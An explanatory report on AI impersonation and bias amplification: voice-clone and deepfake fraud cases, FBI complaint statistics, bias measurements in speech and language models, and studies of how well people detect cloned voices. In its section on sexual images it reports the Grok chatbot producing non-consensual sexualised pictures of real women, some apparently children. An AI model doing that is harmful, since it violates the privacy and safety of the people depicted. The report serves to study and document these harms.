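# AI impersonation and bias amplification: the harms, how they are measured, and the safeguards

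## What are AI impersonation and bias amplification?

AI impersonation means presenting AI output as if it came from a particular person, an institution, a member of some social group, or simply a human being, when it did not. Bias amplification means exaggerating a bias, which makes an AI system's output, or the judgement of the people who use it, more lopsided than some stated point of comparison. Impersonation usually starts with someone who intends to deceive, while bias amplification can happen even when everyone involved means well.

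Both harms arise because generative AI models learn patterns from huge collections of human writing, pictures and recordings, and then produce new material of the same sort. A model can misrepresent a person, for example by producing a politician's voice saying words the politician never said, or a group, for example by drawing nearly every engineer as a man. These falsehoods take almost no effort to repeat, so they can reach far more people than the work of one human forger or prejudiced illustrator.

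### Four kinds of impersonation

The most familiar kind of AI impersonation copies a particular person. In Baltimore, police arrested a school athletic director who had allegedly used a voice clone, synthetic speech that imitates a specific person, to make it sound as if the school's principal had made racist and antisemitic remarks. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri et al., 2026) includes the case in its catalogue of synthetic-voice risks. Such a recording is also a deepfake, the wider term for AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that falsely appear to show something real. Lawyers prefer the term "digital replica" for any realistic computer-made copy of a person's voice or likeness. Digital replicas can be used without deceiving anyone, as when voice actors license theirs to game studios.

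A second kind of impersonation borrows the authority of an institution or office. The FBI has warned of criminals who pose as Chinese police and diplomats to people of Chinese origin in the United States, especially students, then keep them under constant video and audio surveillance and extort money from them. Victims obey because of the office the criminal claims to hold, even if they have never heard the real official's voice.

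AI can also imitate a member of a social group without copying any particular person. Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 English speakers about synthetic voices for *It's not a representation of me*. One of them, who has an Indian accent, said that the only Indian option on a voice assistant sometimes felt like mockery. In a separate survey, the researchers played stock voices from two commercial services to 250 people whose own accents matched the voices' labels, without telling them about the match. Only 12% of the listeners to the "Indian" voices from one service, ElevenLabs, heard an Indian accent, and nobody heard the "Australian" voices as Australian. Language models can do the same in writing when a user gives them a persona, which is an identity to adopt, such as a named person or "a retired Black schoolteacher".

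Finally, a machine can pass for a human being. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) describes "swatting" attacks in the United States, in which anonymous perpetrators use synthetic voices to phone the police with false bomb threats. Officers then shut down schools and hospitals, or force their way into innocent people's homes. The officer who answers the phone only has to believe that the caller is human, not that the voice belongs to a particular person.

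These kinds of impersonation overlap in practice. An AI clone of a diplomat on a video call is at once a copy of a person, a claim to an office and a machine presented as a human. The defences also overlap. They include detectors, software that classifies media as real or AI-generated; watermarks, machine-readable signals built into generated content; and provenance records, signed data attached to a file about how it was made and edited.

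How wide is the field? For V.O.I.C.E., Sharma and colleagues gathered 569 incidents from public databases, 1,067 reports from 187 people in the United States, and 2,221 Reddit posts and comments. They sorted what they found into 82 specific risks, 22 subcategories and six broad categories:

- privacy, safety and data protection
- authentication, cybersecurity and espionage
- the integrity of information
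- individual rights, labour and commerce
- the governance of platforms
- psychological and social harm

Fraud is only part of this. Voice actors, for instance, reported requests for suspiciously long audition recordings, which they took for attempts to harvest their voices. The taxonomy classifies kinds of risk but does not measure their severity or prevalence. Of its 187 informants, 96 were voice actors, so the number of reports would be a poor guide to the risks the general public faces.

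### Bias, and what it takes to amplify it

The word "bias" did not originally imply blame. It comes from an Old French word for a slant and entered English through the game of bowls, where a ball's uneven weight bends its path. Statisticians adopted it for the gap between an expected and a true value. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an opinion survey that reaches people only through their workplaces, and so misses the unemployed and misrepresents the population, whatever the surveyors' intentions. The word later gained a moral sense, as when Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum applied it in 1996 to computer systems that systematically and unfairly discriminate against some people.

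For AI systems, a useful definition of bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or depicts groups. This is narrower than the dictionary definition and does not assume blame. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, which is a trait such as sex, race, age or disability where the law forbids unequal treatment or a study tests for it. Psychologists also use "bias" to mean a systematic error in a person's judgement, and this sense matters when people absorb errors from a machine.

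Researchers have been careless about defining bias and have studied some groups far more than others. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI from ten years of work at four leading venues. They found no working definition of "bias" beyond a mathematical one in 155 of them. Gender was covered in 151 papers, compared with 57 for race or ethnicity, 39 for age, 36 for religion and 25 for nationality. The reviewers screened only the first 250 search results for two of the venues, but gender's lead is so large that it would probably survive a fuller search. Much of what is known about bias in AI therefore concerns men and women, often in particular jobs, and the limited evidence on other groups does not mean that they fare better.

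Bias amplification occurs when a model's output is more biased than its training data. Suppose that 70% of the engineers in a model's training pictures are men. A model that returns 70% men when asked for engineers reproduces this bias, while one that returns 90% men amplifies it. Image generators learn to fit the distribution of their data, so reproduction is unsurprising; *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) describes replication of a bias in the dataset as "more than expected". The data alone does not explain the extra 20 percentage points in the second case.

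A claim that a model amplifies bias must specify the baseline to which its output is compared. The baseline in this example is the training data, but other baselines can lead to different conclusions. If official statistics showed that 95% of working engineers were men, a model whose output is 90% men would understate the imbalance. If the baseline were equal shares of men and women, even output that matched the training data's 70% would be skewed. Studies of whether a biased system makes its users more biased can use a fourth baseline, the users' own earlier judgements.

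Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared disparities in ten open-weight language models with those in official American survey data. A model amplifies a real disparity if its own is in the same direction but larger, dampens it if its own is smaller, and reverses it if its own is in the opposite direction. Each model amplified between 15% and 44% of the effects that put a group at a disadvantage.

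Reversing a difference between groups can be just as damaging as amplifying it. In the survey, Black and Hispanic Americans were 3.8 percentage points less likely than white Americans to smoke marijuana monthly, after controls for sex, age, education and income. When one of the models, Google's Gemma 3 27B, wrote short stories that included such people's education, income and drug use, the comparable gap was 4.3 points in the opposite direction. The stories reflected a stereotype that the survey contradicts, and a test for amplification alone would have no category for this result.

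Cleaner data may not remove bias from language models, because they seem to do more than mirror society. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that studies typically find larger biases in the models' output than in the training data, and that some of the models' biases have no obvious source there, such as a preference for text written by other language models. Balancing the data may not be enough either. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how training shapes models, a designer who wants a certain share of women in the output cannot get it just by putting that share into the training data. Another danger is a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes the data or the belief that shapes its next output. For example, a biased model sways a manager's decisions, and the record of those decisions helps to train the next model.

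### Harms, and the people who answer for them

Bias can lead to harm, but the two are different, and Ghosh and Wilson criticize researchers for using the words interchangeably. They draw on earlier work that distinguishes two kinds of harm a biased system can cause. Allocative harm is the loss of an opportunity, a service or money because of a system's decision, as when a woman misses an interview because a hiring tool ranks women lower. Representational harm is the depiction of a person or group in a demeaning, stereotyped or false way, whether or not anyone loses anything measurable.

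These terms were developed to describe bias, and they fit some impersonation harms better than others. The cloned principal clearly suffered a representational harm. Someone who wires money to a cloned relative also loses money, but "allocative" is the wrong word for that loss because it results from a thief's trick rather than a system's decision.

Responsibility divides between the designer, who builds and supplies an AI system (the "provider" in EU law), and the deployer, who uses it, such as an employer, a bank or a publisher. Hutiri and colleagues draw nearly the same line, between creators and deployers, and also consider whether each intended harm. In 35 incidents involving speech generators, reported between 2019 and 2023, they found no one who had created a generator in order to do harm. The intended harm came from deployers, though creators were also involved in incidents through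 harm that they did not intend but risked for profit or entertainment.

### One tool that can do both

Speech generators, which turn text into spoken audio, show both problems. Michel and colleagues had two services, ElevenLabs and Speechify, clone the voices of their 26 interviewees. Eight people said that the ElevenLabs clone was indistinguishable from their own recording, a quality that would help a fraudster impersonate them. Eight said that the Speechify clone had neutralised their accent, and five that it had given them a wrong one. The group was small and recruited partly through personal contacts, and in the larger surveys listeners rated the clones fairly evenly across accents. Still, the interviews show that voice cloning can expose some customers to impersonation and misrepresent the accents of others.

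Other speech generators pick a voice from a written description of a speaking style, without needing a recording of anyone. In *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models*, Kuan and Lee (2025) gave such instructions to four versions of an open model called Parler-TTS, generating 500 recordings for each of 109 occupations. They had the models read neutral sentences so that only the instruction could account for a change of voice. The table compares the share of female voices in two of the versions with the female share of the training audio, measured in hours.

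| | Parler-TTS Large v1 | Parler-TTS Mini v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training audio | about 44% | about 44% |
| No style instruction | 75.7% | 12.2% |
| "Nurse" instructions | 99.4% | 76.2% |
| "Fisherman" instructions | 10.4% | 15.4% |

It is unclear whether this is amplification. The larger model looks far more biased about nurses than the smaller one when both are compared with equal shares, but less biased when each is compared with its own default. The word "nurse" moves the larger model 24 points from its default and the smaller one 64. The training audio doesn't settle the question, because the 44% figure covers all speakers together and doesn't show how often the data tied nurses to women. Kuan and Lee established a strong link between job and gender in both models, but they call the amplification of society's stereotypes only a possibility, which seems right.

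Testing one word at a time can make that link look more stable than it is. *The Binding Effect* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that another generator, PromptTTS++, gave "nurse" a female voice 99% of the time, but only 17% of the time when the nurse was also described as "high-status" and "reckless".

Impersonation usually involves an intent to harm, which bias amplification doesn't require. If the police are right, the man who cloned the principal's voice had a grudge or a purpose, whereas Parler-TTS could make nurses female without anyone there wanting it to. Some impersonation isn't malicious either. Hutiri and colleagues also record cases in which people made the dead speak for entertainment, or to add a feature to a product, with no wish to hurt anyone. American law addresses harm without intent through the theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful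 if it harms a protected group without adequate justification.

The harms also differ in who can detect them. The principal knew he had never spoken those words and could say so. But a single recording of a nurse with a woman's voice isn't wrong, since many nurses are women. The bias shows up only across many recordings, so someone has to generate hundreds and count how many of the nurses have women's voices. Nor can anyone identify a victim, because no particular male nurse was left out.

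This probably explains a gap in the records. The taxonomy in *Not My Voice!* includes stereotyping, erasure (a group's absence from the output) and homogenisation, but Hutiri and colleagues found no reported cases of these among their 35 incidents. Incident databases depend on somebody noticing an injury and reporting it. That makes them a reasonable source on impersonation but a poor one on bias, so the lack of reported cases is very weak evidence that speech generators do not stereotype.

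## What has AI impersonation done so far?

People have used AI impersonation to drain company accounts, frighten a mother into wiring a ransom, send voters a fake message from their president, and make sexual pictures of people who never posed for them. The quality of the evidence varies widely. In one scheme, prosecutors can say how much each victim lost, but in other cases the only evidence of AI is someone's memory of how a voice sounded.

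### Companies

In one of the largest cases, which is still unproven, federal prosecutors in New York accused three people of stealing about $129 million from companies around the world, in an indictment unsealed on 5 November 2026. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the scheme often began with an email to a company's accounting department that appeared to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. In a phone or video call, the accused then allegedly used AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes the executive's face. The fake executive sent the employee to another impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a major law firm and explained where to wire the money.

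AI seems to have been only part of the deception. Prosecutors say that one of the accused, who mostly played British lawyers, had a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call". The talk of confidentiality gave the employee a reason not to ask colleagues, and the lawyer made an odd request look properly supervised. A cloned voice would have made the first call more convincing, but the other tactics are much older than AI.

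ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies* (2026) lists the alleged losses of six victims. A British financial technology company lost $11.6 million, a Florida pet food company lost $5.2 million, and two hospital systems, a mutual fund company and a bank lost between $2.7 million and $4.8 million each. These losses add up to about $32 million, a quarter of the alleged total. If the other losses were of similar size, the group succeeded about two dozen times. Prosecutors say it targeted thousands of companies between July 2024 and February 2026, so the great majority of its attempts must have failed.

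Police arrested two of the accused in Spain and the third in Britain between June and September 2026, and American extradition requests are pending. The charges include wire fraud, money laundering and aggravated identity theft. *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) puts the maximum sentence at 104 years each. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "super intelligence" where most people would write "artificial intelligence". The alleged conduct needed only imitations of voices and faces, which commercial tools could already produce in 2024.

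*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes the other well-known company case, that of the British engineering firm Arup. In 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong received a message that he suspected was phishing, a fake sent to steal money or passwords. He then joined a video call with what appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. He recognised their faces and voices, but all of them were deepfakes. He paid HK$200 million (about $25.6 million), and Hong Kong police opened an investigation.

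The worker's suspicion was correct, but he dropped it because of the video call. He might have doubted a single imitated boss, but imitations of several familiar colleagues, all behaving normally, made the request more believable. The false lawyer served much the same purpose in the alleged New York scheme. In both cases, the person who sent the money had the authority to send it, so the criminals did not have to break into a payment system.

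### Families

Criminals use the same methods on relatives for far smaller sums. Arshad describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, received in May. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter sobbing and apologising. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours, wiring $5,400 to Mexico from several places. When she could not find her daughter at the grocery store where she was supposed to be released, she phoned her and learned that she had been at work all day. Martinez police are investigating, and Del Mastro does not expect to get the money back.

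The voice may well have been a clone, but the published evidence is that a mother recognized a panicked voice on the phone. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor whom Arshad interviewed, has found that people become more trusting when a voice's timbre merely resembles that of someone they know. A poor clone could therefore work, and so perhaps could a human actor. *Sheriff issues scam warning after South County residents lose thousands of dollars* (Friedman, 2026) reports two cases from San Luis Obispo County, also in California, in which callers said that a family member was under arrest and needed bail money. According to the sheriff's office, the callers put a person on the line who pretended to be the relative, and both victims paid.

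### Officials and voters

People may impersonate officials to get information rather than money. In June 2025 someone posing as Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, contacted at least five people through the messaging app Signal, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. At least two received voice messages in an AI imitation of Rubio's voice. The State Department warned its diplomats in July that the impostor was probably seeking information or access to accounts. It reported no successful theft, and American authorities did not then know who was responsible. The FBI had warned in May that people were posing as senior officials, and it repeated the warning in December.

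Scammers also impersonate local officers, because a threat of arrest frightens people into paying. In October 2026 a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail as part of a scam that used fake arrest warrants. The sheriff's office said the voice was cloned. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*, identifies it as that of "Osceola County Sheriff Steve Moser", but quotes Chris Blackmon as the sheriff and cites a local story about a captain. Lindsay (2026), in *AI scammers clone deputies' voices to demand money from Osceola County residents*, describes the speaker as a deputy. The scammers almost certainly copied the voice of one of the sheriff's officers, not the sheriff. Impersonating a police officer is a felony in Florida, but Cole reports no arrest and no payment by the resident.

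In the best-known election case, thousands of voters received an automated call in a clone of President Joe Biden's voice two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024. The call urged them to save their vote for November, falsely implying that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting again then. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the call and said he had meant it as a warning about AI. Biden won the primary easily, but nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the call.

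The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million to settle claims that it had failed to verify that number properly. Neither penalty was for cloning the president's voice. In June 2025, a state jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate, although he had admitted organising the calls and a recording was publicly available.

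### Sexual images

An AI picture can harm the person it shows even when it fools nobody. From late December 2025, users of the social network X replied to women's photographs by asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to show the women in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the altered pictures in the same public threads. Anyone who read the request knew that the picture was fake, but strangers were still sharing a sexual image of a real woman without her consent. Some of the pictures showed children. The victims lost privacy and safety, which figures for financial losses leave out.

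The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes pictures of people in swimwear. It is a reasonable guide to the scale of the output, but a poor guide to the number of victims because it does not separate altered photographs of real people from figures that Grok invented.

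In mid-January X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked the chatbot. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations the same month. They mainly investigated the companies that ran the tool, whereas police in the fraud cases pursued the people who used such tools.

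### What the complaint figures count

Individual cases show that these harms happen, but not how often. The closest thing to an official count comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online crime. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) tags 22,364 of roughly a million complaints as "AI Related". These complaints account for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in losses across all complaints. The table shows AI-tagged complaints and losses for ten of the main crime types, along with their share of all complaints or losses of that type.

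| Crime type | AI-tagged complaints | Share of type | AI-tagged losses | Share of type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | 1.8% | $18.8 million | 1.4% |
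| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | 3.5% | $1.4 million | 5.2% |
| All AI-tagged complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

The FBI's breakdown of AI-tagged complaints by crime type is incomplete. Each complaint gets a single type, so the types should add up to the total, but they reach only 13,496 complaints and $799 million. About 40% of the AI-tagged complaints have no published type, so the percentages for individual types could be too low. The types for all complaints also fall short of their total, which suggests that the gap comes from the FBI's record-keeping and isn't specific to AI.

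Investment fraud accounts for at least 71% of AI-tagged losses. The FBI describes swindlers who use AI to hold thousands of differently worded conversations at once, or to make videos of celebrities and executives recommending a fake investment. Only the videos copy a particular person. Calls that use a relative's cloned voice, probably the best-known AI scam, account for very little of the total. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to such "distress" scams in 2025.

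Dollar losses are a bad measure of some other crimes. Extortion and harassment together produced 2,527 AI-tagged complaints but only $4.4 million in losses. Someone whose altered photographs are circulating at work may have lost no money. The FBI also records little direct loss from employment fraud, because an impostor who uses a false voice in an online job interview usually wants access to the company's network.

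Four of the FBI's crime types depend mainly on posing as somebody else: business email compromise, tech support fraud, confidence and romance fraud, and government impersonation. Together they drew 128,145 complaints in 2025, with losses of $6.9 billion. Of those complaints, 1,595 (about one in 80) have the AI tag, and they account for 1.1% of the losses. By these figures, AI is a small part of a large problem that predates it, but the tag is unreliable and could overstate or understate AI's role.

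### Why the figures can be too low or too high

The most obvious reason for an undercount is that a successful imitation doesn't reveal to its victim that AI was used. An employee who gets an email and then a call that seem to come from the boss may learn later that both were fake, but not whether the voice was software or a human mimic. If the employee's complaint doesn't mention AI, it won't be tagged as AI-related.

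Most victims probably never complain to the FBI. A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. That year the FBI received fewer than half a million complaints of what it calls cyber-enabled fraud, with losses of $17.7 billion. The survey leaves out companies and the FBI leaves out scams with no online element, but the difference in coverage would have to be very large to explain the gap. In the survey, 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake, about five times the AI-tagged share of FBI complaints. That figure also depends largely on what victims noticed or believed.

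The New York indictment allows a rough check on the FBI's figures. If the alleged $129 million was spread evenly over the scheme's 20 months, this one group's alleged takings in 2025 were about $77 million, more than twice the FBI's $30 million total that year for all business email compromise tagged as involving AI. Some victims were abroad and may have had no reason to complain to the FBI, and the losses may have fallen mostly in other months. Even so, the tagged losses look far too low, at least for companies.

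The FBI makes a weaker argument that AI fraud is undercounted. Investment losses tagged as involving AI were $632 million, while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion, and the FBI concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap is not evidence of it, because the same gap would appear if the other scammers had not used AI.

The FBI may overcount AI fraud because it tags any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence. A complaint about a fake "AI trading" fund would be tagged even if the fraudsters didn't use AI, which may inflate the investment category in particular. A complaint would also be tagged if the victim only guessed that AI was involved. People have learned from news coverage to expect cloned voices, and a guess is hard to check once the call is over.

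Police officers also have to guess whether a scammer has cloned a voice. In ABC11's *Scammers clone Wake County deputy's voice in sophisticated phone scam*, a North Carolina sergeant confirms that a scammer's voicemail used a former deputy's name and sounded like him. The sergeant also says scammers have phoned officers to record their voices. This makes cloning more plausible, but a resemblance on a voicemail is weak evidence of it. The scam also works without a cloned voice. According to AARP's *Seeing is Not Always Believing*, federal prosecutors indicted a Georgia prison inmate for using a smuggled phone to pose as a Florida deputy. The woman he called feared arrest for missing jury duty and paid more than $12,000 into a Bitcoin machine.

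The larger error is harder to identify for scams on individuals than for fraud on companies. Companies keep emails, payment records and sometimes recordings that investigators can check, while a parent who took a scam call on a mobile phone usually has only a memory of it.

### Incident databases and vendors' statistics

Incident databases, which collect cases mostly from the press, have a different weakness, in that they lack a consistent definition of a single incident. The New York indictment might be one entry, although it alleges attempts on thousands of companies. The Grok episode might be one entry, or one for every woman who spoke to a reporter. The Osceola voicemail could become two, since the reports disagree about whose voice it was. Yearly totals, and the changes between them, mostly reflect how interested journalists were in the subject.

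Official figures are not yet enough to establish a trend. The FBI did not record its AI tag in 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier year to compare with 2025. Even where earlier figures exist, comparisons can be misleading. Phishing complaints from people over 60 rose eightfold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024, but the increase was probably due more to how the FBI gathered or sorted complaints than to a sudden change in criminals' habits.

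Companies that sell deepfake detectors and identity checks report large increases in the deepfakes they catch, some above 1,000% in a year. These figures deserve little weight. A firm that caught two deepfakes last year and 30 this year can advertise a rise of 1,400%, though 30 may be a tiny share of the calls it screened. Its count will also rise when it signs new customers or improves its detector, even if criminals make no more attempts. The firm also has an interest in alarming its customers, who often cannot see how it decided that a call was fake. A growth figure would be informative if the vendor followed the same customers in both years, applied the same test to their calls, and published the number of calls it had checked.

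## How is a person copied, and can anyone tell?

Voice-cloning software describes a person's voice as a list of numbers, then generates new speech that fits the description. Listeners who know that some voices are fake do only slightly better than chance at picking out the clones, and people who suspect nothing probably do worse. Detection software does better in the laboratory but loses much of its accuracy on recordings from the internet. When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector flags more genuine recordings than fake ones.

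### From a short sample to a copy

A voice-cloning system has two main parts, an encoder and a generator. The encoder takes a short recording and produces a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents the speaker's voice. The generator takes the embedding and some text, and produces a recording of the text in a matching voice. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which the generator works in two stages. An acoustic model predicts how the sound should change from moment to moment, and a vocoder turns that prediction into audible speech. Some newer systems work more like a language model, representing audio as a sequence of coded units and predicting one unit after another.

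Designers typically train an encoder on recordings of thousands of people, labelled by speaker. It learns to give similar numbers to two recordings of one person and different numbers to recordings of two people. Because it has already learned how voices in general differ, a short sample is enough to place a new voice among them. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings, *a* and *b*, is their cosine similarity:

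(*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it falls towards −1 as they diverge.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, argue that nobody has shown that each person has a stable and unique "voiceprint". People speak differently when they are ill, angry or reading aloud, and recordings also vary with the microphone. Embeddings pick up some of this variation along with the speaker's identity, so an embedding is not a vocal fingerprint, and software that recognises speakers very well under one set of conditions can do much worse under another.

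Cloning is a particular problem for banks that recognise customers by voice. Their software checks whether a caller sounds like the customer without checking whether the caller is human, and a clone is built to sound like the customer. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, expect a system trained only on speakers' names to accept many clones, including some that a person would hear as somebody else. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* reports that the automatic speaker-identification systems used in forensic laboratories also become much less accurate with cloned voices.

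Face replacement also separates identity from performance. The software takes expressions and head movements from a video of one person and appearance from pictures of another, then generates frames that combine them. Older systems mostly used generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Many newer systems use diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains.

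A general-purpose language model can imitate someone's writing from a few sample messages, because it learned to predict text that fits what came before. A forged email also lacks the details that can expose a fake video or recording, such as skin texture or breathing, so a suspicious reader can examine little besides the content and the sender's address.

### What listeners can hear

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested separately whether a voice clone sounds like the right person and whether it sounds human. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with a cheap commercial service, the same one used for the fake Biden call, and gave each of 604 listeners one of the two tests.

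In the identity test, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices were artificial. When both clips were real and came from one speaker, the median listener answered "same person" every time. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker's voice, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. For real clips of two different people with similar voices, the median was only 11%, so listeners weren't simply answering "same person" to every pair.

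In the naturalness test, the other 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated, after hearing two labelled examples of each. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real clips, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About a fifth did no better than chance on the clones.

The 80% figure depends heavily on the recordings. Tang and Groh tested a different cloning system on the voices of 100 public figures, and their 1,290 listeners accepted a clone as the same person only 59% of the time. But the same listeners accepted two genuine recordings of one speaker only 69% of the time. The clips came from different interviews and podcasts, in which a person's voice naturally varies. When both clips came from a single recording, acceptance rose to 91%. The gap between clones and real recordings, just 10 percentage points in this study,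 is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

Researchers have found that viewers take some AI-generated faces for real more often than photographs of actual people, an effect called "hyperrealism". In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in voices. In one experiment, 50 British listeners heard 40 real voices and clones of the same 40 people. They labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference small enough to be chance, so the clones were about as convincing as the real voices but not hyperrealistic.

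Lavan and colleagues also calculated d′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of giving one answer:

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of real voices that a listener calls human, *F* is the share of clones that the listener calls human, and *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A listener who cannot tell clones from real voices has a d′ of 0. The average d′ was 0.10 for clones and 1.30 in a parallel experiment with generic AI voices that did not copy a specific person. The researchers had removed background noise and breaths from both the real and the artificial recordings, which probably made the task harder than it would be with raw audio.

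In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played a selection of the same recordings, once each, to 172 people aged 18 to 30. The participants correctly classified 54% of the voices and 65% of a set of faces. Those who were good at classifying faces were not reliably good at classifying voices, and a person's confidence barely predicted whether they had judged a voice correctly.

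People detect more fakes in tests that include older or weaker generators. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged real speech and recordings from 138 speech systems. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes overall but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, almost the same as in Barrington's test.

### Less trust in real voices

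Müller and Choong were more worried about how people judged real recordings. Players correctly accepted 72.7% of them in a 2021 version of the game, but only 64.1% by 2026, while accuracy on fakes hardly changed. The researchers conclude that people increasingly distrust authentic speech, which could weaken genuine recordings as evidence in courts and journalism.

The drop may come partly from the test itself. Lavan and colleagues found that listeners accepted 81% of real voices as human when they were mixed with generic AI voices, but only 62% of the same recordings when they were mixed with clones. Better fakes in a test can therefore make listeners doubt real speech, even if the public's general attitude has not changed. The 2026 game also used newer collections of real speech, and its players chose to take part. It is good evidence that people reject real voices when they are looking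 for fakes, but weaker evidence that they have become more suspicious in daily life.

### Does training help?

Short training has so far helped very little. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 30 Mandarin speakers judge sentences before and after about 12 minutes of listening to voices labelled "human" or "AI". Average d′ for recognising human speech rose from 0.38 to 0.54, an improvement too small to rule out chance. However, scalp electrodes recorded no significant difference between the brain's responses to human and artificial speech before training, but recorded differences at about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds afterwards.

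The hearing system may therefore register differences that people cannot yet use, in which case longer or better training might help. But the experiment had no untrained group, so the change could also have come from hearing hundreds of test sentences. Participants also became more inclined to answer "AI" after the training, in which two thirds of the voices were artificial. Müller and Choong's players, who were told the right answer after every clip, improved from 67% correct in their first five rounds to 71% after 15, then levelled off at around 20 rounds.

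Advice about what to listen for is just as unreliable. In Barrington's study, the worst performers relied on breathing more than the best ones did. Ivory and colleagues found a slight advantage for people who said they had paid attention to breathing, even though Lavan's team had edited the breaths out of the recordings they heard. Many of Barrington's listeners also mentioned background noise, but it did not help them.

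People may be better at spotting fake voices in longer, less scripted clips. In a follow-up with 30 people, Barrington and colleagues found median accuracy of 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. They suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. This advice is sensible but provisional, because the unscripted clips also tended to be longer and the study was too small to separate the two effects.

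### People who suspect nothing

In all these tests, people are told to listen for a change of speaker or a fake, whereas someone answering a scam call gets no such instruction. Ivory and colleagues point to truth-default theory, which holds that people assume a message is genuine until something makes them suspicious. Asking "real or artificial?" is enough to make them suspicious, so laboratory scores probably overstate how often people notice a fake in ordinary life.

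In *Assessing the Human Ability to Recognize Synthetic Speech in Ordinary Conversation*, Prudký and Firc (2023) tested whether people notice a fake voice when they have no reason to look for one. They exchanged voice messages with volunteers who believed they were helping to test how user-friendly such messages were, and included a deepfake recording in the conversation. Nobody reacted, though some may have noticed something odd and been too polite to mention it. After the researchers revealed the deception, 83.9% of the volunteers could say which message was fake.

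*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for video. British participants watched five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. Among those whose set included a deepfake, 32.9% reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only genuine videos. A third group was warned that at least one video was fake. Only 21.6% of this group picked out the deepfake and nothing else, and nearly half selected more than one video. The warning alone seems to have made many people suspect genuine videos too.

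Time pressure probably makes fakes harder to detect, though none of these studies measured its effect. A parent who hears a sobbing voice and a ransom demand has to decide what to do while frightened, often over a poor phone line and with no second clip for comparison. The parent is paying attention to the emergency rather than to how the voice sounds. Suspicion alone may not be enough to protect someone. The Arup employee had suspected phishing before the faces and voices on the video call reassured him.

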